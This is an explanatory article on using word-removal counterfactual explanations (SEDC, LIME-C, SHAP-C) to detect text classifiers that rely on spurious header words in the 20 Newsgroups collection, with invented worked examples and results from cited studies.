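# Using counterfactual explanations to find text classifiers that are right for the wrong reasons

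## What does it mean for a text classifier to be right for the wrong reasons?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a document to one of a fixed set of classes. Mail services use text classifiers to separate spam from other mail, and advertisers use them to keep their ads off web pages that contain hate speech or pornography. Developers usually build a classifier by collecting labeled documents and running a learning algorithm that finds which words go with which label, rather than by writing the rules by hand. The algorithm has no access to what the labels mean. If the posts about atheism in a collection happen to come through servers that add a certain line to every message, the words in that line may predict the label as well as the word "atheist", or better.

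A classifier trained on such a collection is right for the wrong reasons when it assigns the correct class only because of words that have nothing to do with the topic. It can then misclassify documents that lack those words. One way to catch this before the classifier is used is to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes its output, and then judge whether those words are a good reason for the label. *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) proposed this kind of explanation for classifiers of web pages and news stories.

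### The 20 Newsgroups collection

Much of the work on this fault uses messages from Usenet, a network of public discussion boards older than the web. Each board, or newsgroup, was named for its subject. Ken Lang of Carnegie Mellon University collected about 20,000 Usenet messages in the mid-1990s, according to the computer scientist Andrew McCallum, whose list of datasets includes the original collection. The UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999) lists 1,000 messages for each of 20 groups, including comp.graphics, rec.sport.hockey, alt.atheism and soc.religion.christian. About 4% of the messages were posted to more than one group. The group's name serves as the label, so nobody had to read the messages to label them.

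There are several versions of the 20 Newsgroups dataset. The one that comes with scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, has 18,846 posts, according to scikit-learn's manual page *fetch_20newsgroups*. Another, described in albertvillanova's *Delete legacy JSON metadata* on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, leaves out cross-posted messages and keeps only the From and Subject lines of each header. The version matters because a classifier cannot learn to rely on a line that is missing from its training data.

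The header is the block of metadata above the body of a message. The example below is an invented post to alt.atheism, with a note on what each line is about.

| Line of the post | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| From: jdoe@cs.example.edu (Jane Doe) | the sender |
| Subject: Re: Does morality need a god? | **the topic**, apart from "Re" |
| Organization: Example State University | the sender's institution |
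| Lines: 4 | the length of the body |
| NNTP-Posting-Host: lab12.cs.example.edu | the computer that the post came from |
| In article 123@example.com, K. Smith writes: | the message that Doe is answering |
| > Without God there is no basis for morality. | **the topic**, in Smith's words |
| Atheists keep their promises too. | **the topic** |
| Jane Doe, Computer Science | the sender's signature |

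Three of the nine lines bear on atheism or Christianity. The other six relate to how Usenet formats and delivers messages. *Netnews Article Format* (Murchison et al., 2009), the technical standard for these messages, defines Organization as a short phrase that identifies the poster's organization, and Lines as the number of lines in the body. Some posts also carry a Distribution line, which limits how far the message travels. NNTP-Posting-Host was never a standard field. News servers used it to record where a message had entered the network, so its presence depends on the server rather than on what the poster wrote.

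These lines nevertheless differ from group to group. Scikit-learn's older manual page, *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, warns that almost every group can be told apart by how often the NNTP-Posting-Host and Distribution headers appear. It also lists other clues: whether the sender belongs to a university, how often people quote earlier posts with "In article ...", and the names and addresses of people posting at the time.

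### From a post to a class

A typical text classifier works on numbers, so software first splits the text at spaces and punctuation and counts how often each word occurs in each document. The resulting "bag of words" doesn't record the words' order or position. For example, the field name NNTP-Posting-Host becomes three separate words, and "posting" is counted the same way whether it appeared in the header or in a sentence about posting letters.

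Raw counts give a lot of weight to words like "the". A common remedy is tf-idf, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency. As Martens and Provost set it out, the value of word *j* in document *i* is

x_ij = tf_ij × log(n / n_j),

where tf_ij is the number of times the word occurs in the document, n is the number of documents, and n_j is the number of documents that contain the word. A word that occurs in all 2,000 posts of a collection gets log(1) = 0, however often it turns up. A word found in only 20 of them gets log(100), about 4.6 with natural logarithms, for each occurrence. Most values are zero, since any one post uses a tiny part of the vocabulary. In an example on the older scikit-learn page, 2,034 posts from four groups contain 34,118 distinct words, and the average post has non-zero values for about 159 of them.

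The classifier then turns these values into a score and compares it with a threshold. In a linear model, the simplest case, every word in the vocabulary has a weight, and the score is the sum of each word's value times its weight. For example, one invented linear model uses plain word counts, ignores capitalization, and outputs "atheism" when the score is above zero and "Christianity" otherwise. For Jane Doe's post, it might compute the following, with a weight of zero for every word not listed.

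| Word | Count | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| posting | 1 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| host | 1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| atheists | 1 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| edu | 2 | +0.15 | +0.3 |
| god | 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The score is 2.4, so the model answers "atheism", which is correct. Without "atheists" and "god", the score rises to 2.8, so the model would have given the same answer if Doe had written about gardening. More complicated models, such as a random forest (a vote among hundreds of decision trees), also produce a score, but a table like this one can't show how much each word contributes to it.

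Developers divide the labelled documents into a training set, from which the algorithm learns the weights, and a held-out set, which they don't use for training. The usual measure of a classifier's quality is held-out accuracy, the share of held-out documents it classifies correctly. This measure catches one common failure, because a model that has merely memorised its training documents will do badly on new ones.

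### Spurious features and shortcuts

A spurious feature is a property of the text that correlates with a label in the collected data but is not a reason for the label, and may not correlate with it elsewhere. The word "Posting" in the newsgroup data is an example. Anyone can establish the correlation by counting, without a classifier, but recognizing it as spurious takes some knowledge of what the label is supposed to mean and where the documents came from.

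A shortcut is a spurious feature that a particular trained model relies on. Finding one requires examining the model, not just counting words in the collection, because two models trained on the same posts may rely on different words. One may give "posting" a heavy weight while another gives it none, perhaps because "host" and "nntp" were enough. Even a model with a shortcut will classify some documents correctly for good reasons, because their topic words would have been enough without the shortcut. "Right for the wrong reasons" therefore describes individual predictions that are correct but depend on the shortcut.

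Some spurious features enter through leakage. In *Leakage in data mining* (2012), Kaufman and colleagues define leakage as the introduction of information about the prediction target that should not be available. In the best-known case, a patient's ID number strongly predicted the diagnosis in a medical dataset. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin cite this example from Kaufman and colleagues in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME.

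Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, describe such a case from their own work. They entered KDD Cup 2008, a competition to detect breast cancer from features of mammograms, with training data on 1,712 patients. The patients' ID numbers fell into three separate ranges. Malignant findings occurred in 36% of the 254 patients with IDs below 20,000, 1% of the 414 between 100,000 and 500,000, and 1.7% of the 1,044 above 4,000,000. An ID number has no bearing on whether a lump is cancerous. The team suspected that the organisers had merged records from different institutions, some of which treated cancer while others screened healthy women, and that the ID indicated which institution a record came from. The organisers later explained that they had drawn on different time periods to get more positive cases. Rosset and colleagues added the ID to their model and won the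 competition.

They also argue that using a patient's ID is sometimes legitimate. If the ID ranges had reflected regions where cancer really is more common, a model for use across those same regions could fairly have taken the region into account, though preferably from a more direct indicator than the ID. But if a patient's ID fell in a range because she had cancer, the ID leaks the diagnosis to the model.

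The same test applies to headers, but the result depends on what the classifier is for. A program that files incoming Usenet posts could use the NNTP-Posting-Host line, which also appears in new messages, for as long as the servers' practices stayed the same. But hardly anyone trains on this collection for that purpose. The aim is to tell writing about atheism from writing about Christianity, and the line is worthless for that. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore present the newsgroups as a case of dataset shift, in which the training data differ from the data the model is later used on, rather than as a leak. A version of the collection that kept the Xref line would be a plainer leak, since Xref gives the label itself by listing the groups under which a server has filed the message.

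### Why held-out accuracy misses the fault

The held-out documents come from the same collection as the training documents, so they have the same quirks. Suppose a classifier has learned only to answer "atheism" if the post contains "Posting" and "Christianity" otherwise. The counts below are invented.

| Documents | Atheism posts with "Posting" | Christianity posts with "Posting" | Accuracy of the rule |
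|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 440 of 500 | 40 of 500 | 90% |
| Held-out set | 88 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 90% |
| Posts from a web forum | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |

Let *a* be the share of atheism posts that contain the word and *c* the share of Christianity posts that do. With equal numbers of each, the rule is correct on a fraction ½a + ½(1 − c) of the posts. In the training set that is ½(0.88) + ½(0.92) = 0.90. A random split leaves *a* and *c* about the same on both sides, so the held-out accuracy must also be near 0.90, and a larger held-out set would only estimate it more precisely. On the forum, where no message has a Usenet header, both shares are zero, so the rule classifies every post as Christian and does no better than chance.

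Now suppose a rival classifier uses only words about religion and scores 85% on all three sets. Its held-out accuracy is lower than the first classifier's, so anyone who chose between them on that basis would pick the first, which fails on the forum.

The real collection shows much the same pattern. The blog post *LIME* (2016), which presents the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, reports that "Posting" occurs in 21.6% of the training posts from the atheism and Christianity groups, and that only two of those posts are from the Christianity group. In the test set it occurs in almost 20% of posts, again with only two from Christianity. The invented table exaggerates on one point, because about four in five real posts lack the word. "Posting" alone therefore could not produce the 94% held-out accuracy of one classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues found relying on "Posting", "Host" and "Re".

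Splitting the collection by date, as scikit-learn does, is a harder test than a random split, but the same servers and regular posters can appear on both sides of the date. The ID pattern in the cancer data was also present in the competition's test set. A held-out score can still be a reason for suspicion. Rosset and colleagues advise modellers to decide beforehand what a reasonable model should achieve and to investigate any that does much better. Two groups that argue about the same questions in much the same vocabulary should be hard to tell apart, so a score above 90% is somewhat suspicious, though it doesn't show which words are responsible.

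### What a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation is a smallest change to an input that changes the classifier's output. For documents, Martens and Provost take the change to be the removal of words. Write C(D) for the class that the classifier assigns to document D, and D \ E for the document after someone has deleted every occurrence of the words in a set E. Then E explains the classification if

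1. every word in E occurs in D,
2. C(D \ E) ≠ C(D), and
3. no smaller part of E changes the class when removed.

The third condition makes the set minimal. Without it, the whole document would nearly always qualify.

In Jane Doe's post, the explanation is {posting, host}. Deleting both words lowers the score from 2.4 to −0.1 and changes the class from atheism to Christianity. Deleting only "posting" leaves a score of 0.9, and deleting only "host" leaves 1.4, so neither deletion changes the class by itself. Any set of words whose deletion changes the class must include both, because all the other words that favour atheism add up to only 0.7. A reader told that the post was classified as atheism because of "posting" and "host" can see that something is wrong without using statistics.

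A feature attribution gives each word a number for its contribution to the prediction. For a linear model, the last column of the score table is a feature attribution. LIME produces similar numbers for models that have no such table. It repeatedly deletes random words from the document, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a small linear model to the results. These numbers rank the words, but Martens and Provost object that they do not show which combination of words led to the classification. For example, the scores "posting +1.5, host +1.0, atheists +0.4" do not show how many of these words must be removed to change the class. A counterfactual explanation gives a set of words whose removal changes the class, here {posting, host}, but it omits the contributions of other words, such as "god", which pulled the score toward Christianity.

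Developers also have a cruder habit of listing the words with the heaviest weights. This list describes the model as a whole rather than any one prediction. The heaviest word may not appear in the post in question, and ten words out of 34,118 may contribute little to the prediction for a typical document. A random forest does not have a single weight for each word, so no such list can be made for it.

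None of these tools can show whether a word is a good reason for a classification. For one web page that a classifier had classified as adult content, Martens and Provost obtained the set of words "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". On reflection, they found a sensible explanation for "welcome", which at first looks like an accident of the data. The first page of an adult site often welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age before they continue.

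## How are the words found whose removal changes the decision?

Martens and Provost found the six words on that web page with an algorithm they call SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification). SEDC looks for a set of words that meets the three conditions of their definition, meaning a minimal set whose deletion changes the class. Deleting a word means setting its value, either a plain count or a tf-idf score, to zero. Checking a small set takes only a few runs of the classifier, but a document of ordinary length contains far too many sets to check them all.

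### One post with four explanations

A second invented model for the atheism and Christianity posts is linear and small enough to work through by hand. An empty post scores −1.05 (the intercept). The model uses only four words: "Posting" adds 0.9 to the score, "Host" 0.7, "god" 0.3 and "moral" 0.2. It classifies a post as "Christianity" when the score is below zero and as "atheism" otherwise. A post that contains each word once scores −1.05 + 2.1 = 1.05.

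| Words deleted | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.05 | atheism |
| Posting | 0.15 | atheism |
| Host | 0.35 | atheism |
| god | 0.75 | atheism |
| moral | 0.85 | atheism |
| Posting, Host | −0.55 | **Christianity** |
| Posting, god | −0.15 | **Christianity** |
| Posting, moral | −0.05 | **Christianity** |
| Host, god | 0.05 | atheism |
| Host, moral | 0.15 | atheism |
| god, moral | 0.55 | atheism |
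| Host, god, moral | −0.15 | **Christianity** |

Removing any of four sets of words changes the class, and all four sets are minimal. {Host, god, moral} is minimal even though it has three words, because removing only two of them doesn't change the class. The three pairs that include "Posting" are also minimum-size, which means that no smaller set changes the class.

How a developer judges the model may depend on which of the four explanations they see. {Posting, Host} looks like an obvious fault. {Host, god, moral} looks like a fairly sensible explanation with one odd word, though it comes from the same model and the same post. Without "god" and "moral" the post still scores 0.55, so the header words are enough for the answer "atheism". Without "Posting" and "Host" it scores −0.55, so the topic words are not enough.

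Decisions often have more than one explanation. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, describe a system that flags a card payment made abroad at a casino. If the system would have allowed the payment at home, and would also have allowed it abroad for something the cardholder usually buys, then the location and the type of purchase are two separate explanations. They suggest ranking explanations by how relevant their features are to the person asking. Someone looking for shortcuts will do better with several explanations per document, since the first may happen to include mostly words that are legitimate evidence for the label.

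### Why trying every combination takes too long

A complete search tries removing each word on its own, then every pair, then every set of three, and so on, skipping any set that contains an explanation it has already found. For the four-word post, this takes the twelve classifier runs shown in the table. But the number of sets grows very fast with longer documents, because a document with m distinct words has m! / (k!(m − k)!) sets of k words. The average post in scikit-learn's four-group example has about 159 distinct words, which form 12,561 pairs, 657,359 sets of three and about 20 billion sets of six. At a thousand classifications a second, the sets of six alone would take nearly eight months.

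Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, timed a complete search on a model that predicts people's gender from the films they have watched, so films took the place of words. For a user who had watched 34 films, the search took 117 minutes to find an explanation made up of six films. For a user with 151 films, the program ran out of memory after going through the sets of four films, of which there are more than 20 million. Complete search remains practical for very short texts, such as search queries or posts on Twitter.

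### SEDC step by step

SEDC skips most of these sets by using the classifier's score as a guide, so it needs a classifier that outputs a score as well as a class, as most classifiers do.

1. Classify the full document and record its score.
2. Delete each word on its own. If the class changes, record the word as an explanation. If not, put the word on a list together with the new score.
3. Pick the entry on the list that has moved the score furthest toward a change of class. Make new sets by adding each other word of the document to it in turn.
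4. Discard any new set that contains an explanation already on record, because such a set can't be minimal.
5. Delete each remaining set from the document. Record it as an explanation if the class changes, and add it to the list if not.
6. Go back to step 3, and stop after a fixed number of rounds. Martens and Provost set the limit at 30.

Computer scientists call step 3 best-first search and step 4 pruning. The pseudocode that Martens and Provost published never removes an entry from the list after expanding it, so a program that followed it exactly could pick the same entry in every round. Ramon and colleagues added a step to prevent this.

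On the four-word post, deleting single words gives scores of 0.15, 0.35, 0.75 and 0.85, none below zero. Deleting "Posting" lowers the score most, so SEDC expands it to {Posting, Host}, {Posting, god} and {Posting, moral}, and all three change the class. It then expands "Host". It has already tested {Host, Posting}, so it tries only {Host, god} and {Host, moral}, and neither changes the class. {Host, god} has the lower score, 0.05, and adding "moral" to it produces the fourth explanation. SEDC has run the classifier eleven times, one fewer than the complete search, because it never tried {god, moral}.

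The saving is much larger for a post of normal length. If SEDC can simply keep adding the best next word until it has an explanation of s words, it makes

m + (m − 1) + … + (m − s + 1) runs,

which is never more than s × m. For a post of 159 distinct words and an explanation of six, that comes to 939 runs, or about a second at the speed assumed above. Martens and Provost point out that the size of the vocabulary doesn't enter into this cost, since SEDC only deletes words that the document contains. A vocabulary of a million words would make the search no longer.

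### Why the first explanation is minimum-size for a linear model

Martens and Provost proved that, for two-class linear models, the first explanation SEDC's best-first search finds contains the fewest words possible. The proof assumes that a word's value is positive when the word is present and zero when it is absent, as with counts and tf-idf. The result also covers logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability without changing the order of the scores. In many other problems, best-first search can miss the best answer, because a choice that looks good early on may not lead to it.

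The proof uses the fact that each word in a linear model contributes to the score independently. Word j contributes its weight times its value, β_j × x_j, and deleting a set of words lowers the score by the sum of their contributions. For any given number of deletions, deleting the words with the largest contributions lowers the score the most. SEDC adds words to its sets in order of contribution, largest first. Suppose its first explanation has k words. Then deleting the k − 1 words with the largest contributions did not change the class. Any other k − 1 words have contributions that add up to the same or less, so deleting them can't change the class either. Hence no explanation has fewer than k words.

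In the example, the score has to fall by more than 1.05 to change the decision. No word contributes more than 0.9, so removing one word is not enough, and any two-word explanation is the smallest possible.

The same reasoning allows a faster search. A program can sort the document's words by contribution and delete them from the highest down until the class changes, which takes only s runs. Martens and Provost left this search out of their implementation because they wanted one program for all types of classifier.

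The theorem doesn't help choose among explanations of equal length. In their preprint, Ramon and colleagues break such ties by choosing the set that lowers the score most, which here would be {Posting, Host}. The theorem also doesn't extend to a classifier for three or more classes built from several two-class models, because the final answer depends on several sets of weights.

### Nonlinear models

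In a nonlinear model, the effect of deleting one word can depend on which other words are still there. Suppose that a classifier starts from −0.7 and adds 1.0 if the post contains "Posting" or "Host" or both, plus 0.3 for "god" and 0.2 for "moral". The post with all four words scores 0.8. Deleting "Posting" and "Host" together gives −0.2 and changes the class, so {Posting, Host} is an explanation, and the only minimal one. But deleting either word alone leaves the score at 0.8, so SEDC ranks both last. It expands "god", then {god, moral}, and changes the class only after deleting all four words. The resulting explanation isn't minimal, because it includes the topic words "god" and "moral" as well as the header words.

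Martens and Provost therefore added a clean-up step, which checks whether removing only some of the explanation's words still changes the class. In this example, it would drop "god" and "moral" from the explanation and leave {Posting, Host}. They report that the step was never needed in their experiments.

A shorter explanation that uses some different words might also exist, but the clean-up step can't find it. Martens and Provost tried to find one by replacing two words of an explanation with one other word from the document, then three words with two, and so on up to five. This shortened fewer than 1% of the explanations, each by one word, and took up to two hours per explanation, so they left this step out too. For the models they tested, losing the guarantee seems to have made little difference.

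Complexity theory gives a reason not to expect a search that is both fast and guaranteed to succeed for every model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard it is to decide whether changing at most k yes-or-no features of an input can change a model's output. This problem is similar to deleting words, except that features can be switched on as well as off. For linear models and single decision trees, the paper shows that the time needed grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. For neural networks with at least one hidden layer, the problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a typical document may be easy.

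### How SEDC performed on web pages

Martens and Provost tested SEDC on 25,706 web pages from a firm that helps advertisers avoid objectionable content. Half the pages had adult content, and the vocabulary had 73,730 words. They trained two support vector machines, a common type of classifier, on 90% of the pages. One was linear, and the other was made nonlinear by a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores a page by its similarity to certain training pages. They then looked for explanations of up to 30 words for test pages that the models had classified as adult.

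| | Linear model | RBF model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test pages | 96.2% | 93.3% |
| Share of pages explained | 84% | 82% |
| Average size of the smallest explanation | 15.1 words | 11.1 words |
| Average number of explanations of that size | 12 | 18 |
| Average time to the first explanation | 3 seconds | 169 seconds |

The RBF search took longer mainly because the RBF model is slow to run, not because SEDC had to go back and try other branches. Martens and Provost ran everything in Matlab on a desktop computer, so the times are a poor guide to how long a faster program would take. The number of equally short explanations is more informative. A typical page had a dozen or more, and the true number may be higher because the search stopped once it had ten.

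About one page in six had no explanation within the 30-word limit. Some of these pages contain many words that each slightly favor the adult class. Others contain so many strong words that, even after 30 are deleted, enough remain to keep the page in that class. One page needed about 40 deletions before its class changed. A higher limit would produce explanations for more pages, but a list of 40 words is hard to judge.

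The linear model's mistakes were easier to explain than its correct answers. SEDC explained 90.3% of the pages that the model had wrongly classified as adult, with 9.2 words on average, and 76.0% of those it had rightly classified as adult, with 15.3 words. Deleting only "searches" and "airline" changed the class of one harmless page. This is convenient for finding mistakes, but answers that are right for the wrong reasons are among the correct ones, which were harder to explain in this study.

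Martens and Provost also measured how well a list of the model's highest-weighted words could explain its decisions. They counted a page as explained if at least one of its explanations used only words on the list. The list needed more than 2,000 words, about 3% of the vocabulary, to explain half of a sample of 100 pages. It needed over 700 words to include "porn" and over 10,000 to include "xxx". The list has to be long because different pages depend on different words. The explanations for the 100 pages used 810 different words in total, some of them Spanish.

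A decision tree trained to imitate the model was no more useful, because it had 327 nodes, too many to read comfortably, and agreed with the model on only 87% of pages. The ranking that covered the pages best ordered words by how often they occurred in SEDC's explanations. A developer who wants an overview of a model can therefore collect explanations for many documents and see which words recur.

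### How LIME and SHAP work

Feature attributions are another way to choose which words to delete. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs for thousands of copies of a document, each with a random number of words missing. It weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. The coefficients of the fitted model are the attributions.

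Ribeiro and colleagues normally limit the fitted model to a few words so that people can read it. With 5,000 copies, they explained one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. They acknowledge that no linear model will describe the classifier well if it is strongly nonlinear even close to the document. One can detect this by comparing the fitted model's predictions with the classifier's outputs on the copies.

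SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Imagine adding the words of a post to an empty document one at a time and noting how much each word changes the score. In a nonlinear model, the amounts depend on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. For word j in a document of m distinct words, this works out to

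φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the score of a document that contains only those words. Lundberg and Lee's general definition averages over possible values of a missing feature, but for text it is simpler to treat a missing word as deleted.

For the linear model with four words, the Shapley values are the words' contributions: 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. In the nonlinear example, "Posting" raises the score by 1.0 if it is added before "Host" and by 0 if it is added after, and the same is true of "Host" with respect to "Posting". Each of the two comes first in half of all orders, so each has a value of 0.5. The values for "god" and "moral" remain 0.3 and 0.2. The four values add up to 1.5, which is the difference between the full post's score of 0.8 and the empty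 post's score of −0.7.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once. The values add up in the way just shown, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much with every combination of the other features. Calculating the values exactly involves 2^m sets of words, so in practice SHAP estimates them from a sample of those sets. Lundberg and Lee also show that fitting a linear model as LIME does, but with particular weights for the copies, gives the Shapley values.

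Like other feature attributions, these numbers don't show how many words have to be deleted to change the class. Fernández-Loría and colleagues add that a feature can have a large effect on the score without affecting the decision, if removing it leaves the score on the same side of the threshold.

### Deleting words in order of attribution

Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, add the missing step by deleting words in order of attribution, highest first, until the class changes. They call the method LIME-C when it uses LIME attributions and SHAP-C when it uses SHAP attributions. Both versions apply the fast search for linear models to a linear approximation of a model that may not be linear.

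On the nonlinear example with exact Shapley values, SHAP-C would delete "Posting" and "Host" first and stop with the correct pair, whereas SEDC had to delete all four words. The Shapley values reflect what happens when both header words are missing, which SEDC doesn't measure when it deletes one word at a time. But the order is only a rule of thumb, and the words deleted first may be unnecessary, so the resulting set isn't always minimal. LIME-C and SHAP-C also use random samples, so they can give different explanations for the same document on different runs, while SEDC always gives the same one.

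The methods also differ in how many times they run the classifier. LIME-C and SHAP-C, as Ramon and colleagues set them up, run it 5,000 times to compute the attributions and then once for each word they delete. For a post of 159 distinct words, SEDC would need that many runs only if the explanation had about 36 words, assuming it never went back to an earlier set.

Ramon and colleagues compared the three methods on 13 datasets. Ten recorded people's behavior, such as films watched or pages liked on Facebook, and three consisted of text: tweets about airlines, tweets sorted by topic, and 20 Newsgroups with atheism as the class to detect. They trained a linear and a nonlinear model on each dataset and explained up to 300 predictions per model. They limited each explanation to 30 features and allowed at most five minutes to find it. SEDC stopped after its first explanation or after 50 rounds.

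| Average share of predictions explained | SEDC | LIME-C | SHAP-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | 99.3% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Nonlinear models | 88.7% | 92.7% | 90.6% |

SEDC did better on linear models, as the theorem would suggest, but worse on nonlinear ones. The gap was widest for the neural network trained on Facebook likes, where SEDC explained 70% of predictions and LIME-C explained 94%. In some of these nonlinear models, deleting any single feature left the score unchanged, as with "Posting" and "Host" above. SEDC then had to choose at random where to continue and often used up its 50 rounds.

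None of this affected the text datasets. On all three, SEDC explained every prediction of both the linear and the nonlinear model, and the other two methods explained at least 98.9%. For each method, half of the explanations had no more than two words. For the linear newsgroup model, deleting random words until the class changed took a median of 11 words, so all three methods do pick out words that matter.

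On a fraud dataset with very few positive cases, SHAP-C gave every feature an attribution of zero for a quarter of the nonlinear model's predictions, so it had nothing to sort. Increasing the number of copies from 5,000 to 7,000 fixed the problem. LIME-C explained every prediction on the same data.

SEDC was usually the fastest, with a median time under one second for every model. On the linear newsgroup model it took 0.2 seconds, while the other two methods each took about three. But SEDC's times varied more, because they depend on the length of the explanation. On data from a dating site, where the average user had rated over 200 others, a quarter of SEDC's searches took more than three seconds, while three quarters of LIME-C's took less than one second.

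The 2019 preprint, which used a two-minute limit and reported slightly lower averages for nonlinear models, recommended LIME-C as the best all-round alternative. The published version recommends no single method and proposes combining them instead. LIME or SHAP would set the order in which SEDC tries the words, and SEDC would keep looking for shorter explanations after finding the first.

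## What did removing words show about classifiers trained on messages with headers?

Most of the messages in 20 Newsgroups date from the spring of 1993, and researchers had used them as a benchmark for nearly two decades when Martens and Provost ran SEDC on them for an appendix to their 2014 paper. They wanted to show that the method works on something other than web pages, and weren't looking for faults in the data.

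### Seven classifiers and their explanations

Martens and Provost used the seven broad categories that begin the groups' names, such as comp for computers and rec for recreation, instead of the 20 groups. For each category, they trained two support vector machines, one linear and one with an RBF kernel, to separate its posts from all the others. They used 60% of the posts for training and 40% for testing. The data contained word stems, so "believe" and "believes" both appear as "believ".

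| Category | Number of groups | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, RBF | Average smallest explanation, linear | Average smallest explanation, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alt | 1 | 81.5% | 76.8% | 2.7 words | 2.5 words |
| comp | 5 | 93.7% | 94.9% | 3.1 words | 3.3 words |
| misc | 1 | 92.8% | 90.5% | 1.9 words | 1.8 words |
| rec | 4 | 94.2% | 93.6% | 2.4 words | 2.4 words |
| sci | 4 | 85.4% | 83.1% | 2.7 words | 2.7 words |
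| soc | 1 | 94.2% | 90.2% | 1.8 words | 2.4 words |
| talk | 4 | 88.5% | 86.8% | 2.5 words | 2.0 words |

Only one of the 20 groups belongs to alt, so a program that never answered "alt" would have an accuracy of about 95%. Martens and Provost give their accuracies "for the positive classifications", which suggests that the percentages don't cover all the test posts.

The explanations are much shorter than those for web pages, where SEDC needed 11 to 15 words. With a limit of ten words, SEDC explained between 89% and 98% of the linear models' positive classifications, depending on the category, and between 82% and 97% of the RBF models'. With a limit of 30 words, it explained all of them. A reader can easily notice a strange stem in a set of two or three but might miss it in a set of 15.

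Martens and Provost printed up to three explanations for each combination of newsgroup and assigned category. Most explanations for correct classifications are sensible, with stems such as "microsoft", "hardwar" and "space". Many of the errors are understandable. A classifier put a sci.med post about organ donation into alt because of the single stem "atheist". Classifiers also confused cars and computers because of the stem "window", and tended to put advertisements from misc.forsale in the category of the item for sale.

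Other errors are harder to justify. The classifiers put one atheism post in comp because of the stem "unm" alone, and one graphics post in alt because of "umd" alone. Martens and Provost name these stems as possible signs of overfitting, meaning that the models had learned patterns that appeared in their training posts by chance. They don't investigate this further or discuss where the stems came from.

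### Where the odd words came from

Both stems look like parts of university addresses, unm.edu for New Mexico and umd.edu for Maryland. Raw posts from the collection help identify several others. The origins in this table are inferences from those posts and neighboring stems, not findings of Martens and Provost.

| Stems in the explanation | Group of the post | Category assigned | Probable origin |
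|---|---|---|---|
| unm | alt.atheism | comp (wrong) | a University of New Mexico address; "carina", in another explanation for the same error, may be the computer's name |
| umd | comp.graphics | alt (wrong) | a University of Maryland address; people with such addresses also wrote in alt.atheism |
| mathew | sci.crypt | alt (wrong) | the name of a regular in alt.atheism |
| kmr4po, read | comp.sys.mac.hardware | alt (wrong) | an address beginning "kmr4@po", also found in alt.atheism |
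| enterpoop, lcs, mit | comp.windows.x | comp (correct) | computers at MIT |
| ico, bibl, moral, god, believ | alt.atheism | alt (correct) | for "ico", the host name vice.ico.tek.com |

"Kmr4po" is the easiest to interpret because it can't be an English word. It seems to come from an email address that lost its @ sign, which joined the parts on either side. The classifier had apparently learned to associate this person with atheism, and so it misclassified a post about Macintosh hardware. It seems to have misclassified the post about cryptography in the same way, because of the word "mathew". These were ordinary test posts from the same collection, so the held-out score counts the errors but doesn't show their cause.

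The comp.windows.x post is a better example of an answer that is right for the wrong reasons. The group was about the X Window System, software for graphical displays. *20 News Groups*, a copy of the collection on Hugging Face, includes a post from this group with the line "NNTP-Posting-Host: enterpoop.mit.edu", and "lcs" probably stands for MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. The classifier no longer puts the post in comp when the three stems are deleted, so its correct answer depended on an address. The address has some connection to the topic because X came out of MIT, but a magazine article about X wouldn't include it.

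"Ico" very likely comes from vice.ico.tek.com, a computer at the electronics company Tektronix from which a frequent poster wrote to the atheism group. Martens and Provost use the explanation containing this stem to show how to read their table, but they don't remark on the stem. They also write that explanations of correct answers are usually related to the topic in an intuitive way, and four of the five stems here certainly are.

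All three explanations for that post contain "ico", "bibl", "moral" and "god", and differ only in the fifth stem. If they came from the linear model, those four stems contributed most to the score, because SEDC adds words in order of contribution. Part of someone's address would then be among the strongest evidence of atheism, alongside "god". This still doesn't make the answer right for the wrong reasons, because each set is minimal. Deleting "ico" alone would have left the post in alt, and so would deleting only the other four, which are topic stems.

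Some stems are ambiguous even when the raw posts are available. "Distribut" and "univers" recur in explanations of errors across several groups. Both could come from headers. A post about Windows 3.1 in *newsgroups mini*, another copy on Hugging Face, has the lines "Organization: University of British Columbia" and "Distribution: world". But stemming also turns "universe" and "universal" into "univers", and "distribut" could come from a sentence about distributing software. "Wustl", which appears in an explanation of an atheism post that the classifier put in misc, is less ambiguous because it is the domain name of Washington University in St. Louis.

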